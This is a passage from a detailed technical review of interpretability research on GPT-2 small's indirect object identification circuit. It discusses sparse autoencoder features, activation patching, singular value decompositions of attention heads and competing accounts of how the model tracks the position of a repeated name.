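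The evidence for the features' proposed meanings is weaker than the evidence for their effects. Kissane and colleagues inferred the meanings by reading the passages of web text on which each feature is most active, along with the earlier words that contributed most, and they describe this reading as "shallow". When two of them rated 30 random features from layer 5, they found a clear meaning for 80% (95% confidence interval 61% to 92%). A feature can also look consistent in its strongest examples but respond to other things at lower strengths. At this stage, "before or after 'and'" was still a plausible hypothesis about what the features meant.

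All three features come mainly from head 5.5. On both kinds of prompt, this head attends from S2 to the token after S1, but the information it moves to S2 differs. On a BABA prompt, the token after S1 is "and". If the head copies what it attends to, it moves "and" to the second John, producing a familiar type of feature, "the word after the earlier copy was X". Kissane and colleagues counted 450 features of this type, for various words, in a small two-layer model.

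The ABBA case is harder to explain. The token after S1 is a verb such as "went", and "and" comes two tokens before it. Head 5.5 can move information about "and" from the position of "went" only if an earlier layer has already put it there. How the model does this is an open question.

### The same contrast in layers 3 and 6

Kissane and colleagues repeated the search in layer 6, which contains induction head 6.9, and in layer 3, which contains duplicate token head 3.0. The features with the largest effects again depended on "and", although the search did not target it. In layer 6 they found L6.F17410, a feature for a loosely repeated token whose first occurrence came before "and", and L6.F13836, a feature for a repeated name whose first occurrence came before "and".

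The layer 3 feature, L3.F7803, is active on a duplicate token whose earlier copy came straight after "and" or "or". In the 20 examples that Kissane and colleagues show, the earlier copy follows "and" in 15, "or" in four and "&" in one. In one example, the feature is active on "Flores" at the start of a sentence, and the contribution comes from an earlier "and Flores drove to". The caption to the examples also describes the earlier copy as almost always preceded by "and" or "or", but the feature's label, "previously followed by 'and'/'or'", gives the opposite order.

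L3.F7803 marks a repeated token that previously came *after* a conjunction, and is therefore a counterpart of the ABBA feature in layer 5. The wrong label is probably a grammatical slip, since "previously followed" and "was previously followed by" differ by only two words but have opposite meanings. A reader who trusted the label would expect the feature to matter on BABA prompts.

The hypothesis may also be too narrow. A quarter of the examples involve "or" or "&", so the feature appears to respond to more than the word "and".

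### What the original prompts could not separate

The original data could not have led to this hypothesis by ruling out the alternative, because all 15 of Wang and colleagues' templates introduce the names as "[B] and [A]", and the ABBA versions swap the two. In every prompt, the name before "and" is also the first name, and the name after it is the second. No analysis of these prompts, however fine-grained its nodes, can distinguish a name's position relative to "and" from its order among the names.

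The distance between S1 and S2 is another matter, because the templates differ in length. Compare two prompts that follow them:

- "The store Mary and John went to had a drink. Mary gave it to"
- "Then, Mary and John were thinking about going to the store. John wanted to give a drink to"

In both prompts, the repeated name recurs nine tokens after its first occurrence, although that first occurrence comes before "and" in the first prompt and after it in the second. Patching from one template into another could therefore have tested the distance conjecture with existing prompts. Wang and colleagues instead used donor prompts that kept the same sentence and rearranged the names.

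One template contains "and" twice: "Then, Mary and John had a long argument, and afterwards Mary said to". Both opening names come before the second "and". If the heads only tracked whether a name came somewhere before an "and", they could not distinguish Mary from John here, so the relevant "and" must be the one next to the name.

Other researchers have described the signal by the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues interpret its main part as an instruction not to attend to the name in first, or second, position in the opening clause. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, still defines the position signal as whether the subject came first or second. This definition and the one based on "and" classify prompts of the standard form identically. They differ on a sentence such as "When the dog and John met Mary at the store, John gave a drink to", where John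 comes after "and" but is the first of the two names.

### Two tests without the dictionary

Kissane and colleagues checked their hypothesis without the SAE. They rewrote the prompts, ran the model on the rewritten versions, and patched the complete attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2 into runs on the original prompts. These two layers contain all four of the circuit's induction heads.

They scored each patch by how much of the logit difference survived, relative to setting the same outputs to zero:

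$$\text{share kept}=\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{zero}}}{LD_{\text{original}}-LD_{\text{zero}}}$$

A patch scores 100% if it does no damage and 0% if it does as much damage as deleting the outputs. A patch that supplies misleading information can score below 0%.

In the first test, the donor prompts differed from the originals in almost everything except which side of "and" the repeated name was on. They had different names, an extra opening such as "It was a nice day", and extra words between S1 and S2. For the original "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a donor might be "It was a nice day. When Anna and Tom went to the store in the middle of town, Tom gave a drink to". The patch kept 93% of the logit difference.

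This is strong evidence against the distance conjecture. If the heads in layers 5 and 6 passed on a distance, such as "six tokens back", the donor's extra words would have made that distance larger, and the S-inhibition heads would have steered attention away from the wrong token. The result also agrees with the earlier finding that the heads at S2 carry hardly any information about which name it is. The remaining 7% might come from any of the three changes, since the test made them all at once.

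The score measures only what layers 5 and 6 contribute. The duplicate token heads (0.1, 0.10 and 3.0) ran on the original prompt throughout, and some of their output reaches the S-inhibition heads directly. L3.F7803 suggests that layer 3 also uses the conjunction, but the patch did not test that layer. A distance signal could still exist in layer 0.

The second test changed only one word in the donor prompts, replacing "and" with "alongside", and kept the names, the length and the order. If the heads passed on "the second name in the sentence", this should have made no difference. But the patch kept only 43%, far less than when the names, the opening and the spacing all changed together.

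The two tests correspond to the two halves of the proportionality standard. Keeping the side of "and" while changing other things tests whether it is enough for the effect, and changing "and" alone tests whether it is required. The result is fairly clear on whether it is required, but less clear than 93% suggests on whether it is enough, because the donors also kept the order of the names. John is the second name in the original, and Tom is second in the donor.

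### Is it "and", or any joining word?

Kissane and colleagues conclude that the position signal is "solely determined" by whether the name comes before or after "and". They also repeated the second test with five other replacements, and the results spread widely:

| In place of "and" | Opening of the donor prompt | Logit difference kept |
|---|---|---|
| plus | When Mary plus John went | 67.8% |
| with | When Mary with John went | 46.9% |
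| alongside | When Mary alongside John went | 43.6% |
| , (comma) | When Mary, John went | 34.5% |
| besides | When Mary besides John went | 33.2% |
| including | When Mary including John went | 28.9% |

The average is 42%, so "alongside" was a fair choice for the main test. All six replacements do substantial damage. A signal that depended only on the order of names would have survived them, so the part of the conclusion that rules out such a signal holds.

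The word "solely" is harder to defend. If only "and" mattered, all six replacements should work equally badly, but "plus" keeps more than twice as much as "including". "Plus" is also the closest of the six to "and" in meaning and grammar. These results and the "or" and "&" examples in layer 3 suggest that the heads respond to words joining two items, with "and" as the most typical case. The table doesn't include "or" and "&", which would be the most informative replacements. If they kept more than "plus", the case for a general signal about conjunctions would be much stronger.

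The ranking does not prove this reading either. The comma scores poorly even though it joins items in many lists, but "When Mary, John went" is a broken sentence rather than a list. Several of the replacements change the grammar as well as the word, and a head may write something unusual at S2 just because the text is unusual. "Plus" may also score well because GPT-2 small represents it with a vector similar to that of "and", even if the model has no category of conjunctions.

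It is also unclear what the surviving 43% consists of, and some of it may have nothing to do with position. Layers 5 and 6 contain 24 heads, many of which write at S2 for other reasons, and later parts of the model may depend on their usual output. Zero ablation removes that output too, so restoring it would raise the score even if the donor carried no position signal. Using the heads' average output over three-name prompts as the zero point would separate this general output from the position signal.

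Some of the 43% may also come from a real signal about the order of the names, in addition to the one about "and". Swapping the names in the "alongside" donors so that John comes first would test this. If the score doesn't change, the order has no effect of its own. If the score falls, the heads use both signals. Patching from the sentence about the dog and John would also help. It should act like an ABBA donor if the heads follow the conjunction, and like a BABA donor if they follow the order of the names.

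The published scores give one average for each word, but separate averages for the two prompt types would also be useful, because the replacement affects them differently. In a BABA prompt, the induction head attends directly to the replaced word. In an ABBA prompt, it attends to the unchanged word "went", so the replacement can affect only information that has moved there from two positions back. If the replacement did much more damage on BABA prompts, the "and" account would describe the behaviour on those prompts better than on ABBA prompts.

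On present evidence, the heads in layers 5 and 6 pass on the position of the repeated name relative to the word that joins the two names. The patching results support this account, which corrects the distance conjecture that Wang and colleagues had offered only as an expectation. Their main claim, that the S-inhibition heads receive information about S1's position, still holds and is now more precise.

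### Did anyone need a dictionary to find this?

The tests that support the new account use rewritten prompts and patches of whole layers. Wang and colleagues used both techniques in their 2022 paper but did not think of changing the word "and" in the prompts.

The idea was not obvious from the attention patterns alone. Head 5.5 attends to the token after S1 on every prompt, so someone studying it as a single node would say it does induction in both cases. The features split this behaviour into two outputs and showed which word each depends on. But a reader who knew that induction heads copy the next token might have noticed that on BABA prompts the next token is always "and". An experimenter could also find the important word without an SAE, in around ten experiments. The stretch from the first name to S2 is about ten tokens long, so they could replace one token at a time, patch layers 5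 and 6 from each altered prompt, and see which replacement hurts performance.

The history of these observations also gives mixed evidence on the need for SAEs. Kissane and colleagues thank Keith Wynroe for independently making "related observations" about the circuit, but they don't describe his method, so his work can't count for or against that need. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), Ge and colleagues, who also worked with learned features, report features related to "and" on this task. Kissane and colleagues regard their own contribution as testing how such features behave and ruling out other explanations.

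The dictionary was useful mainly for suggesting where to look. It narrowed a vague question about position to a short list of candidates, and a few minutes of reading web text was then enough to suggest an experiment that nobody had published in the year and a half since the original paper. The confirmation doesn't depend on the dictionary, so the 93% and the 43% would stand even if the SAE's features turned out to be poor units for describing the model.

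### Where the dictionaries fail on this task

Kissane and colleagues tested how well their SAEs worked in each layer. They replaced the attention output of one layer at a time with its reconstruction, this time without the error term, and ran the IOI prompts. If the reconstruction keeps the information needed for the task, the logit difference should stay the same. They also measured how far the model's probabilities for all next words had shifted, using the KL divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed. For comparison, they mean-ablated each layer with averages from three-name prompts.

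The table sets these results beside the SAEs' scores on ordinary text, where 100% would mean that the reconstruction costs the model nothing and 0% that it is no better than deleting the layer's output:

| Layer | Role in the original circuit | Score on ordinary text | Logit difference on IOI with the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Duplicate token heads | 99% | Clearly lower |
| 1 | None | 78% | About the same |
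| 2 | Previous token head | 90% | About the same |
| 3 | Duplicate token head | 84% | About the same |
| 4 | Previous token head | 88% | About the same |
| 5 | Induction heads | 85% | About the same |
| 6 | Induction head | 82% | About the same |
| 7 | S-inhibition heads | 83% | Clearly lower |
| 8 | S-inhibition heads | 76% | Clearly lower |
| 9 | Name movers and backups | 83% | Higher |
| 10 | Name mover, negative name mover and backups | 85% | Higher |
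| 11 | Negative name mover and backups | 89% | Higher |

In layers 9 to 11, the relatively high KL divergence shows that the reconstructions were changing the model's predictions, and the logit difference happened to move in the favourable direction. The higher values there are therefore not evidence that these SAEs improve the model, though the logit difference alone might suggest it. Kissane and colleagues suspect that the SAEs lack features for the negative name mover heads, which normally lower the correct answer's logit, but they did not investigate this further.

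An SAE's score on ordinary text poorly predicts whether it passes on IOI. Layer 0 has the best score and fails, while layer 1 has the second worst and passes. Layers 5 and 10 have the same score and opposite results. Part of the reason may be that the score compares the SAE's reconstruction with deleting the layer's output entirely, which can do so much damage that even a rough reconstruction scores well. Kissane and colleagues note that this baseline, zero ablation, may be too harsh. Another part is that predicting ordinary text seldom depends on which of two names occurred twice, so an SAE can lose that information with almost no effect on its average score.

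They then tested the layers of each class of heads together, recomputing each reconstruction with the earlier ones already in place. The reconstructions still worked for the previous token heads (layers 2 and 4) and the induction heads (layers 5 and 6), but not for the sets that included layer 0 or any layer from 7 onwards.

Kissane and colleagues' tentative explanation for the split is that a middle layer may need only a few general features, such as one for any repeated token, while a late layer may need a separate feature for each name it might predict. These name features would be rare in the training text and hard for an SAE to learn. If that is right, larger dictionaries or better training should help. The explanation fits layers 9 to 11 best, where the heads copy names. It does not obviously cover layer 0, or the position signal in layers 7 and 8, which should be as general as any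 feature in layer 5.

These failures kept Kissane and colleagues from describing the whole circuit in terms of features. Layers 5 and 6 write the "and" features at S2. The S-inhibition heads read them there and write at END, in the layers whose SAEs lose information the task needs. The evidence therefore covers what these heads receive from the induction heads much better than what they pass on. To follow the features further, the researchers worked from the weights of the S-inhibition and name mover heads, without an SAE for the layers in between.

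## How do earlier heads steer the heads that copy the name?

The S-inhibition heads write to the residual stream at END, and the name movers compute their queries from that stream. Wang and colleagues established this by patching whole heads, which showed that the queries change, but not what changes in them or what they match at the names' positions. Later researchers used the model's weights to study this step in more detail. A head's matrices determine how anything it reads will affect a later head, so researchers can trace a direction from S2 through an S-inhibition head and into a name mover's attention score by multiplying matrices.

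### A lookup table for one route

Kissane and colleagues followed a single route: from the attention output of layer 5 at S2, through S-inhibition head 8.6, into the query of name mover 9.9. Let *a* be the layer 5 output at S2, and *x* the stream that head 9.9 reads at the second of the two opening names. This route's part of head 9.9's attention score for that name is

$$\left(W_{OV}^{8.6}\,a\right)^{\top}W_{QK}^{9.9}\,x$$

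The expression leaves out normalisation and the attention weight that head 8.6 puts on S2. Neither *a* nor *x* means much as a list of 768 numbers, but SAEs can rewrite both as sums of features. If feature *i* has strength $f_i$ and direction $a_i$ at S2, and feature *j* has strength $g_j$ and direction $b_j$ at the name, the score becomes

$$\sum_{i,j} f_i\,g_j\left(W_{OV}^{8.6}\,a_i\right)^{\top}W_{QK}^{9.9}\,b_j\;+\;\text{terms with constants or errors}$$

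Everything after $f_i\,g_j$ comes from the dictionaries and the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. The result is a lookup table of how much each pair of features adds to the attention score when both are active. Head 8.6 enters only as a matrix, so the calculation doesn't need the SAEs for layers 7 and 8, which lose information on this task.

Only a few entries in the table are large:

| Where the feature is active | Features | Proposed meaning |
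|---|---|---|
| S2, on BABA prompts | L5.F7515, L5.F27535 | Repeated token whose earlier copy came before "and" |
| S2, on ABBA prompts | L5.F44256, L5.F3047 | Repeated token whose earlier copy came after "and" |
| The second name, on both | L9.F16927, L9.F4444 | Name that follows "and" |

The eight pairs formed by four features at S2 and two at the name explain 62% of the variance in the scores over 100 prompts. All the entries that involve an error term together explain about 15%. If the shares add up, the remaining 23% or so comes from minor feature pairs and constants. Three of the four S2 features also stood out when Kissane and colleagues ablated features one at a time, while the fourth, L5.F3047, is new. The overlap is a useful check because the ablations measured effects on the model's output, whereas the table comes from multiplying weights.

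The features at the name fill a gap in the original account. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads act through the name movers' queries, but a query has an effect only if it matches something in a key. According to the table, earlier layers have already marked Mary or John as "the name after 'and'", and the query from END either raises or lowers attention to the marked name. Head 9.9 can therefore find the name without counting back tokens. The labels for the two name features come from reading examples, like those for the layer 5 features, and Kissane and colleagues did not test the labels separately.

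Whether the pairs raise or lower the attention score for the second name's position depends on the order of the names. On ABBA prompts, the second name is John, the wrong answer, and the pairs lower the score. On BABA prompts, the second name is Mary, the right answer, and the pairs raise it. Kissane and colleagues conclude that the S-inhibition heads are partly doing "IO-boosting" on BABA prompts.

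### Lowering one name or raising the other

The softmax divides each exponentiated score by the sum of them all, so attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. It therefore isn't obvious that lowering John's score differs from raising Mary's.

Take three tokens: Mary, John and the first token of the prompt, which stands in for everything else. All three start with a score of 0. Then lower John's score by 2, or raise Mary's by 2 instead, and do the same again with the first token's score at −6:

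| First token's score | Change | Weight on Mary | Weight on John | Weight on first token | Mary minus John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 0 | John lowered by 2 | 0.468 | 0.063 | 0.468 | 0.405 |
| 0 | Mary raised by 2 | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.680 |
| −6 | John lowered by 2 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.760 |
| −6 | Mary raised by 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.000 | 0.761 |

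After any of the four changes, Mary gets about 7.4 times as much attention as John, since $e^2\approx7.4$. When the first token's score is −6, it gets almost no attention, so lowering John's score and raising Mary's give almost the same weights. When the first token's score is 0, the weights differ a lot, because lowering John's score sends half of the freed attention to the first token, while raising Mary's takes attention away from it.

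A name mover copies each name roughly in proportion to its attention, so the last column tracks the head's contribution to the logit difference. When the third token competes for attention, raising Mary's attention score contributes 68% more than lowering John's by the same amount. The three name movers put 0.59 of their attention on the IO name on average, leaving 0.41 for S1 and all other tokens. The difference between raising the IO name's score and lowering S1's matters more in GPT-2 small if more of that 0.41 goes to tokens other than the two names.

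Wang and colleagues' patching experiment could not have detected the difference. When they patched all four S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended more to S1 and less to IO, but the softmax produces that result whichever score the heads had been changing. The name "S-inhibition" fits the attention weights on both kinds of prompt, because the heads lower John's weight in both, but on this route it fits their effect on the scores only for ABBA prompts.

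Even that correction is provisional, because Kissane and colleagues decomposed the score for the second name only. On BABA prompts, the same route might also lower the score for John, so that it both inhibits and boosts. A rise in Mary's score does not by itself show that she receives more attention, since adding the same amount to every token's score would leave attention unchanged. Showing that the heads boost IO also requires measuring the route's contributions to the scores for John and the rest of the prompt. The analysis covers only one of the four S-inhibition heads and one of the three name movers, and it does not test how attention changes when the eight pairs are removed.

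The new account makes a prediction that the old one doesn't. It can be tested with a prompt that has a third name away from the "and", such as "Anna was at home. When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". If the heads only push attention away from John, they give Mary no advantage over Anna, but if they raise the score of the name after "and", Mary's score should rise relative to Anna's. In the ABBA version, "When Mary and John went to the store", the same features would lower John's score without favoring Mary or Anna. Mary's lead over Anna should therefore be larger in the first prompt, the BABA version, than in the ABBA version. Mary is also one name closer to END in the BABA version, so an experimenter would need matching prompts without a repeated name to control for her position.

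### Splitting a head into singular vectors

An SAE has to learn its directions from text. A head's own weights supply another set. The *singular value decomposition* (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple ones:

$$W=\sum_{k}\sigma_k\,u_k\,v_k^{\top},\qquad W x=\sum_k \sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot x)\,u_k$$

The vectors $v_k$ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and the same is true of the vectors $u_k$. The *singular values* $\sigma_k$ are never negative and are ordered by convention from largest to smallest. Each term takes the input's component along $v_k$, multiplies it by $\sigma_k$, and writes the result along $u_k$. For example, with $v=(1,0)$, $u=(0,1)$ and $\sigma=3$, the input $(2,5)$ gives the output $(0,6)$, and the 5 has no effect.

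The value-output matrix $W_{OV}$ of a head in GPT-2 small has 768 rows and 768 columns but only 64 non-zero singular values, because the head squeezes its input through 64 numbers. The same is true of $W_{QK}$, for which each term contributes to an attention score the product of a reading at the attending token and a reading at the attended one:

$$x_t^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_s=\sum_{k}\sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot x_t)\,(v_k\cdot x_s)$$

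The calculation uses no prompts and no training, so nobody can tune the directions to produce a desired effect on the IOI task. The drawback is that SVD forces the directions to be at right angles, even though the model's features may not be. If a head reads two features that lie at 60 degrees to each other, the SVD will return mixtures of them.

### One direction per S-inhibition head

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, used this decomposition to look for what they call communication channels: a few directions in the residual stream along which an earlier head writes and a later head reads. They began with the *composition score*, a measure that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021 for how strongly one head's output matrix feeds into a later head's input matrix:

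$$\mathrm{CS}(W_1,W_2)=\frac{\lVert W_1W_2\rVert_F}{\lVert W_1\rVert_F\,\lVert W_2\rVert_F}$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For whole heads, the score was mostly noise, since pairs that Wang and colleagues had shown to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

Merullo and colleagues got a different result when they scored the sender's 64 components one at a time. Component 8.6.2 (the third in head 8.6, since numbering starts at zero) has a composition score with name mover 9.9 that is five standard deviations above the average of the other 63. The other S-inhibition heads also have one dominant component each. Duplicate token head 3.0 uses two, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, to reach the S-inhibition heads through their values. The method failed for the route from previous token heads to induction heads, which runs through keys, so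 some heads may not communicate through low-dimensional channels.

To test whether the channels matter, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value at a time to zero and measured the *inhibition score*, head 9.9's attention to IO minus its attention to S1. Removing the component with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14%, though removal had little effect for head 7.3. The reductions are small in absolute terms, but the other three S-inhibition heads were still active each time. Within a head, the effect was generally concentrated in one or two of the 64 components.

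A single component can write only along one line, so one number describes its output at END. To find out what that number represents, Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of head 8.10 with a chosen multiple of the vector for component 8.10.1, on 100 prompts with IO first and 100 with S first. Multiples in one direction shifted head 9.9's attention away from the first name, and multiples in the opposite direction shifted it away from the second, regardless of which name was correct. The replacement bypasses head 8.10's attention, so it carried no information from S2 about the repeated name. Neither random heads nor components outside the channels shifted head 9.9's attention in this way.

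This fits well with the sign change that Kissane and colleagues found. A single axis running from "avoid the first name" to "avoid the second name" could carry both the ABBA and the BABA signal. The two analyses used different units on the same circuit, but they could easily be compared by passing the layer 5 features L5.F7515 and L5.F44256 through component 8.6.2 and checking whether they land on opposite sides of zero. If they do, the dictionary features and the singular vector describe the same signal; otherwise, at least one of the descriptions is incomplete.

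Merullo and colleagues describe the signal as the relative position of the names. Their two-name prompts join the names with "and", so these prompts can't separate "the second name" from "the name after 'and'". In lists of more than two objects, scaling one component moved head 9.9's attention only to the first or the last object. Setting three components together (7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.6.10) could direct it to particular objects in between, which a signal with only two values, before and after a conjunction, could not do. At around nine or ten objects, the regions of the grid of settings that selected different objects began to break up. But the experimenters chose the settings themselves, from a grid that ran from −100 to 100 on each axis. The result shows which queries head 9.9 can respond to, but the S-inhibition heads may seldom produce most of them.

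Attention is only an intermediate step, so Merullo and colleagues also patched the channel directions between pairs of slightly different IOI prompts and measured the effect on the model's answer. The patch removed 97.5% of the logit difference on average and reversed the model's preference in 35% of cases. Patching a single direction that Makelov and colleagues had optimised for this effect removed 111.5% and reversed the preference in 45.1% of cases. Directions read off the weights therefore have an effect close to that of an optimised direction.

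When Wang and colleagues patched the whole heads to swap the name order, the logit difference fell by 128%, to −0.99. Compared with that result, the channels carry about three quarters of the position information that the four heads pass on. This fraction is only a rough guide, because the two papers use different prompts and patches. Some position information may still lie outside the dominant components.

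Wang and colleagues found the position signal, and Merullo and colleagues mainly added an account of its format. The later work showed that a head can carry the signal as one signed number, and that an experimenter can set that number by hand to choose which name the model avoids. This counts as a refinement of the original account because it is a new and successful prediction about an intervention.

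### Comparing all 64 directions at once

The composition score gives more weight to directions with large singular values, and Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, argue that this is why it works poorly for whole heads. Their alternative ignores the sizes. An S-inhibition head can write anywhere in a 64-dimensional subspace of the stream, and a name mover's query reads from another. The *projection kernel* measures how far the two overlap:

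$$\mathrm{PK}(\mathcal S,\mathcal S')=\sum_{i=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_i$$

The first angle $\theta_1$ is the smallest between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later $\theta_i$ is the smallest angle between directions at right angles to those already chosen in their own subspaces. The score ranges from 0 for subspaces at right angles to 64 for identical ones. If each subspace is spanned by 64 axes of the residual stream and the two subspaces share exactly ten of them, the score is 10.

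For random subspaces of this size, Yamagiwa and colleagues' formula gives a mean score of 5.33 and a standard deviation of about 0.11. If the subspaces shared exactly one direction and were otherwise random, the expected score would rise to about 6.17, nearly eight standard deviations higher. In principle, the measure could therefore detect a channel as narrow as the ones in *Talking Heads*. But the scores for trained heads spread more widely than the random ones, and Yamagiwa and colleagues warn against using the formula as a significance test.

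Among the highest overlaps between one head's output and another's query, they found those from S-inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6 and to backup name movers 10.1 and 10.6. They also tested how well each measure picks out heads with a known role. They ranked 9,504 pairs of heads and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. A random ranking would score about 0.25, because they had given a role to 36 of the 144 heads:

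| Route | Projection kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| Output to query | 0.446 | 0.227 |
| Output to key | 0.451 | 0.352 |
| Output to value | 0.289 | 0.215 |

The composition score for whole heads is near chance on two of the three routes, consistent with the noise Merullo and colleagues found. The projection kernel does better on the query and key routes, but on the value route it is barely above chance, and three other similarity measures do better. The 36 heads differ slightly from Wang and colleagues' circuit because Yamagiwa and colleagues added heads that behave like previous token or induction heads on random text, and replaced head 0.10 with head 0.5 among the duplicate token heads.

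The weak result for values is a limitation for IOI because the position signal travels from the heads at S2 to the S-inhibition heads through values, according to both the original path patching and the dictionary features. Among the 20 strongest value overlaps, only one connects two heads with known roles, and it runs from 10.0 to 11.3, too late in the model to be that step. Weights alone also can't show at which token two heads interact, so a large overlap between 8.10 and 9.6 is consistent with a message at END but doesn't establish that the message is sent there.

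For this circuit, the projection kernel recovers some connections that were already known, without running a prompt, but makes no new prediction about the task. It is more useful for models that nobody has studied yet. Yamagiwa and colleagues also tested it on heads with annotated IOI roles in two other small language models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, where it again beat the composition score on average.

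### Following one attention score on one prompt

Merullo and colleagues split the sender's matrix and worked mostly from weights. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, instead split the receiver's query-key matrix and worked with particular prompts. The attention score for a pair of tokens is a sum of 64 terms, one for each singular value, when the head's constants are included. They noticed that a few terms are usually large and positive, while the rest roughly cancel.

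They define the noise as the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less, and the signal as the remaining terms. Suppose a head had only six terms: 5, 3, 1, 0.5, −0.4 and −1.5. The last four sum to −0.4, and adding the 3 would make the sum positive, so the signal is 5 and 3. These sum to 8, close to the true score of 7.6. In GPT-2 small, the signal typically has 20 terms or fewer, and often just two or three.

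The signal terms define a small subspace on the query side and another on the key side. Franco and Crovella then measure how much each earlier head wrote into them. For an earlier head that wrote the vector *o* at the attending token, the contribution is

$$c=\sum_{k\in\text{signal}}\sqrt{\sigma_k}\;u_k\cdot o$$

and the formula for the attended token has $v_k$ in place of $u_k$. The square root divides the credit for each term equally between the two tokens. Heads with large contributions become the sources of edges in a graph, and the procedure repeats from each of them back through the model.

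Franco and Crovella applied this method to 256 IOI prompts built from Wang and colleagues' 15 templates. Tracing a prompt takes one ordinary run of the model. Unlike path patching, the method needs no counterpart prompts and does no damage that late heads could compensate for. Franco and Crovella report that their traces generally recover heads known to work together and show redundant paths in more detail than earlier studies. They also report that the traced edges generally affect the model's ability to do the task. The traces leave out what the MLPs contribute, as does most work on this circuit.

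Franco and Crovella also disagree with Merullo and colleagues. They find that different singular vectors matter for different inputs, and they object that *Talking Heads* selected one or two by hand and relied on a score that is the same for every input. Some of this conflict may arise because the two papers decompose different matrices. Head 8.6 can write its message along a single direction that is a mixture of several of head 9.9's singular vectors. The message then has one dimension in 8.6's directions but may need five or ten terms in 9.9's.

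They trace a head only when it puts more than half its attention on one token. For a name mover at END, that token is normally Mary, so the trace explains why her score is high. The trace would include an earlier head that raised Mary's score but miss one that only lowered John's, because John's score is not analyzed. If Kissane and colleagues are right about the order of the names, traces from name movers should give head 8.6 more credit on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts. Decomposing the difference between the two names' scores in the same way would treat raising Mary's score and lowering John's equally.

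### Directions inside the name movers

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) studied what the individual singular directions of a head do, including in the name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. They decomposed every head and MLP in GPT-2 small into these directions and gave each direction a mask value between 0 and 1. They then trained the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original while using as few directions as possible. Where a mask reduced a direction in a value-output or MLP matrix, they filled in activations from a corrupted prompt.

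On IOI, the trained masks kept about 9% of the directions and preserved much of the model's behaviour. Accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.70. The exact-match score was 0.77, which apparently means that the masked and full models predicted different tokens on about a quarter of the prompts.

Ahmad and colleagues then examined individual directions in the query-key matrices, which they number from one. They described each by the kinds of token that receive high or low scores from it:

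| Head | Direction | Scores high | Scores low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | 7 | Names | Verbs such as "went" and "gave" |
| 9.9 | 51 | Names, especially early ones | Repeated mentions |
| 9.9 | 16 | First mentions of a name | Second mentions |
| 10.0 | 6 | Names and places such as "zoo" | Verbs and function words |
| 10.0 | 20 | The indirect object, in 54 to 59% of cases | |

Each of these heads also has directions that favour the first token of the prompt. Most of the other directions help to explain how a name mover finds names, which Wang and colleagues had taken as given. In head 9.6, for example, direction 7 gives names an average score of 3.52 and verbs −4.44. Scoring names above verbs doesn't help a head choose between two names, however.

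Direction 16 of head 9.9 looks more relevant. It scores second mentions 2.31 lower than first mentions on average, which might help explain why the head doesn't attend to the second John (S2), from which it would copy the same wrong name. Ahmad and colleagues compare this to the job of the S-inhibition heads, but the comparison is misleading because the name movers mainly choose between IO and S1. Both are first mentions, and nothing at S1 can yet show that John will come up again. The effect also looks modest. Their formula for a direction's score omits the division by 8 before the softmax. If 2.31 is the difference before that division, it reduces the weight on a second mention by about 25% relative to a first.

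Direction 20 of head 10.0 gives the indirect object the higher score in approximately 54 to 59% of cases. This is well below the model's accuracy, although Ahmad and colleagues describe it as "closely mirroring the empirical success rates of the model on the IOI task". GPT-2 small preferred IO to S on 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' prompts. Ahmad and colleagues report a lower accuracy of 0.79 for the full model, perhaps because they used a stricter measure or different prompts, but even their masked model reaches 0.70.

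A better comparison is with chance, which would be 50% if the direction's score for IO is being compared with its score for S. On 1,000 prompts, the size of the test set, 54% would be about two and a half standard errors above 50%, and 59% nearly six. That would be a real but slight preference, and it could come from name order alone. A direction that always favoured the second name would score 55% on a set in which 55% of the prompts were BABA.

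Separate figures for ABBA and BABA prompts would settle this, and would also show which directions take part in the choice. In each term of a name mover's attention score, the key side can mark a name as first or second, or as before or after "and", but not as the right answer. To favour the IO in both orders, the reading on the query side has to change with the prompt, and the S-inhibition heads change it. The relevant directions in heads 9.9 and 10.0 are therefore those whose reading at END shifts between ABBA and BABA prompts. An average over both orders hides this shift, and a direction whose reading shifted perfectly with the order would favour the IO far more often than 59% of the time.

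Ahmad and colleagues accept that their method doesn't yet establish what each direction causes. The masks show that a set of directions is roughly enough to reproduce the output, but they did not test how changing individual directions affects the answer on IOI. They ran that kind of test only on another task, completing sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" or "she", where they set the gender-related directions to their average values for the opposite gender. At natural strength, this turned 83.5% of "he" predictions into "she" but only 4.7% of "she" predictions into "he". Doubling the strength raised the figures to 100% and 67%. Setting direction 20 to its average values for the opposite name order would show whether head 10.0 uses it to choose between Mary and John.

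## Can the name's position be found in a single direction?

Merullo and colleagues read their directions off the weights of the S-inhibition heads. Another approach is to choose the effect a patch should have, such as making GPT-2 small answer "John" instead of "Mary", and search for the direction that best produces it. Makelov and colleagues ran this search at two places in layer 8. They found a direction in the residual stream at END that carries the position of the repeated name by every test they tried. They also found a direction in the hidden activations of the layer's MLP that seems to carry it, although that MLP plays almost no part in the task. A single direction can therefore hold the position signal, but a successful patch isn't enough to show that a particular direction does.

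### Searching for a direction by its effect

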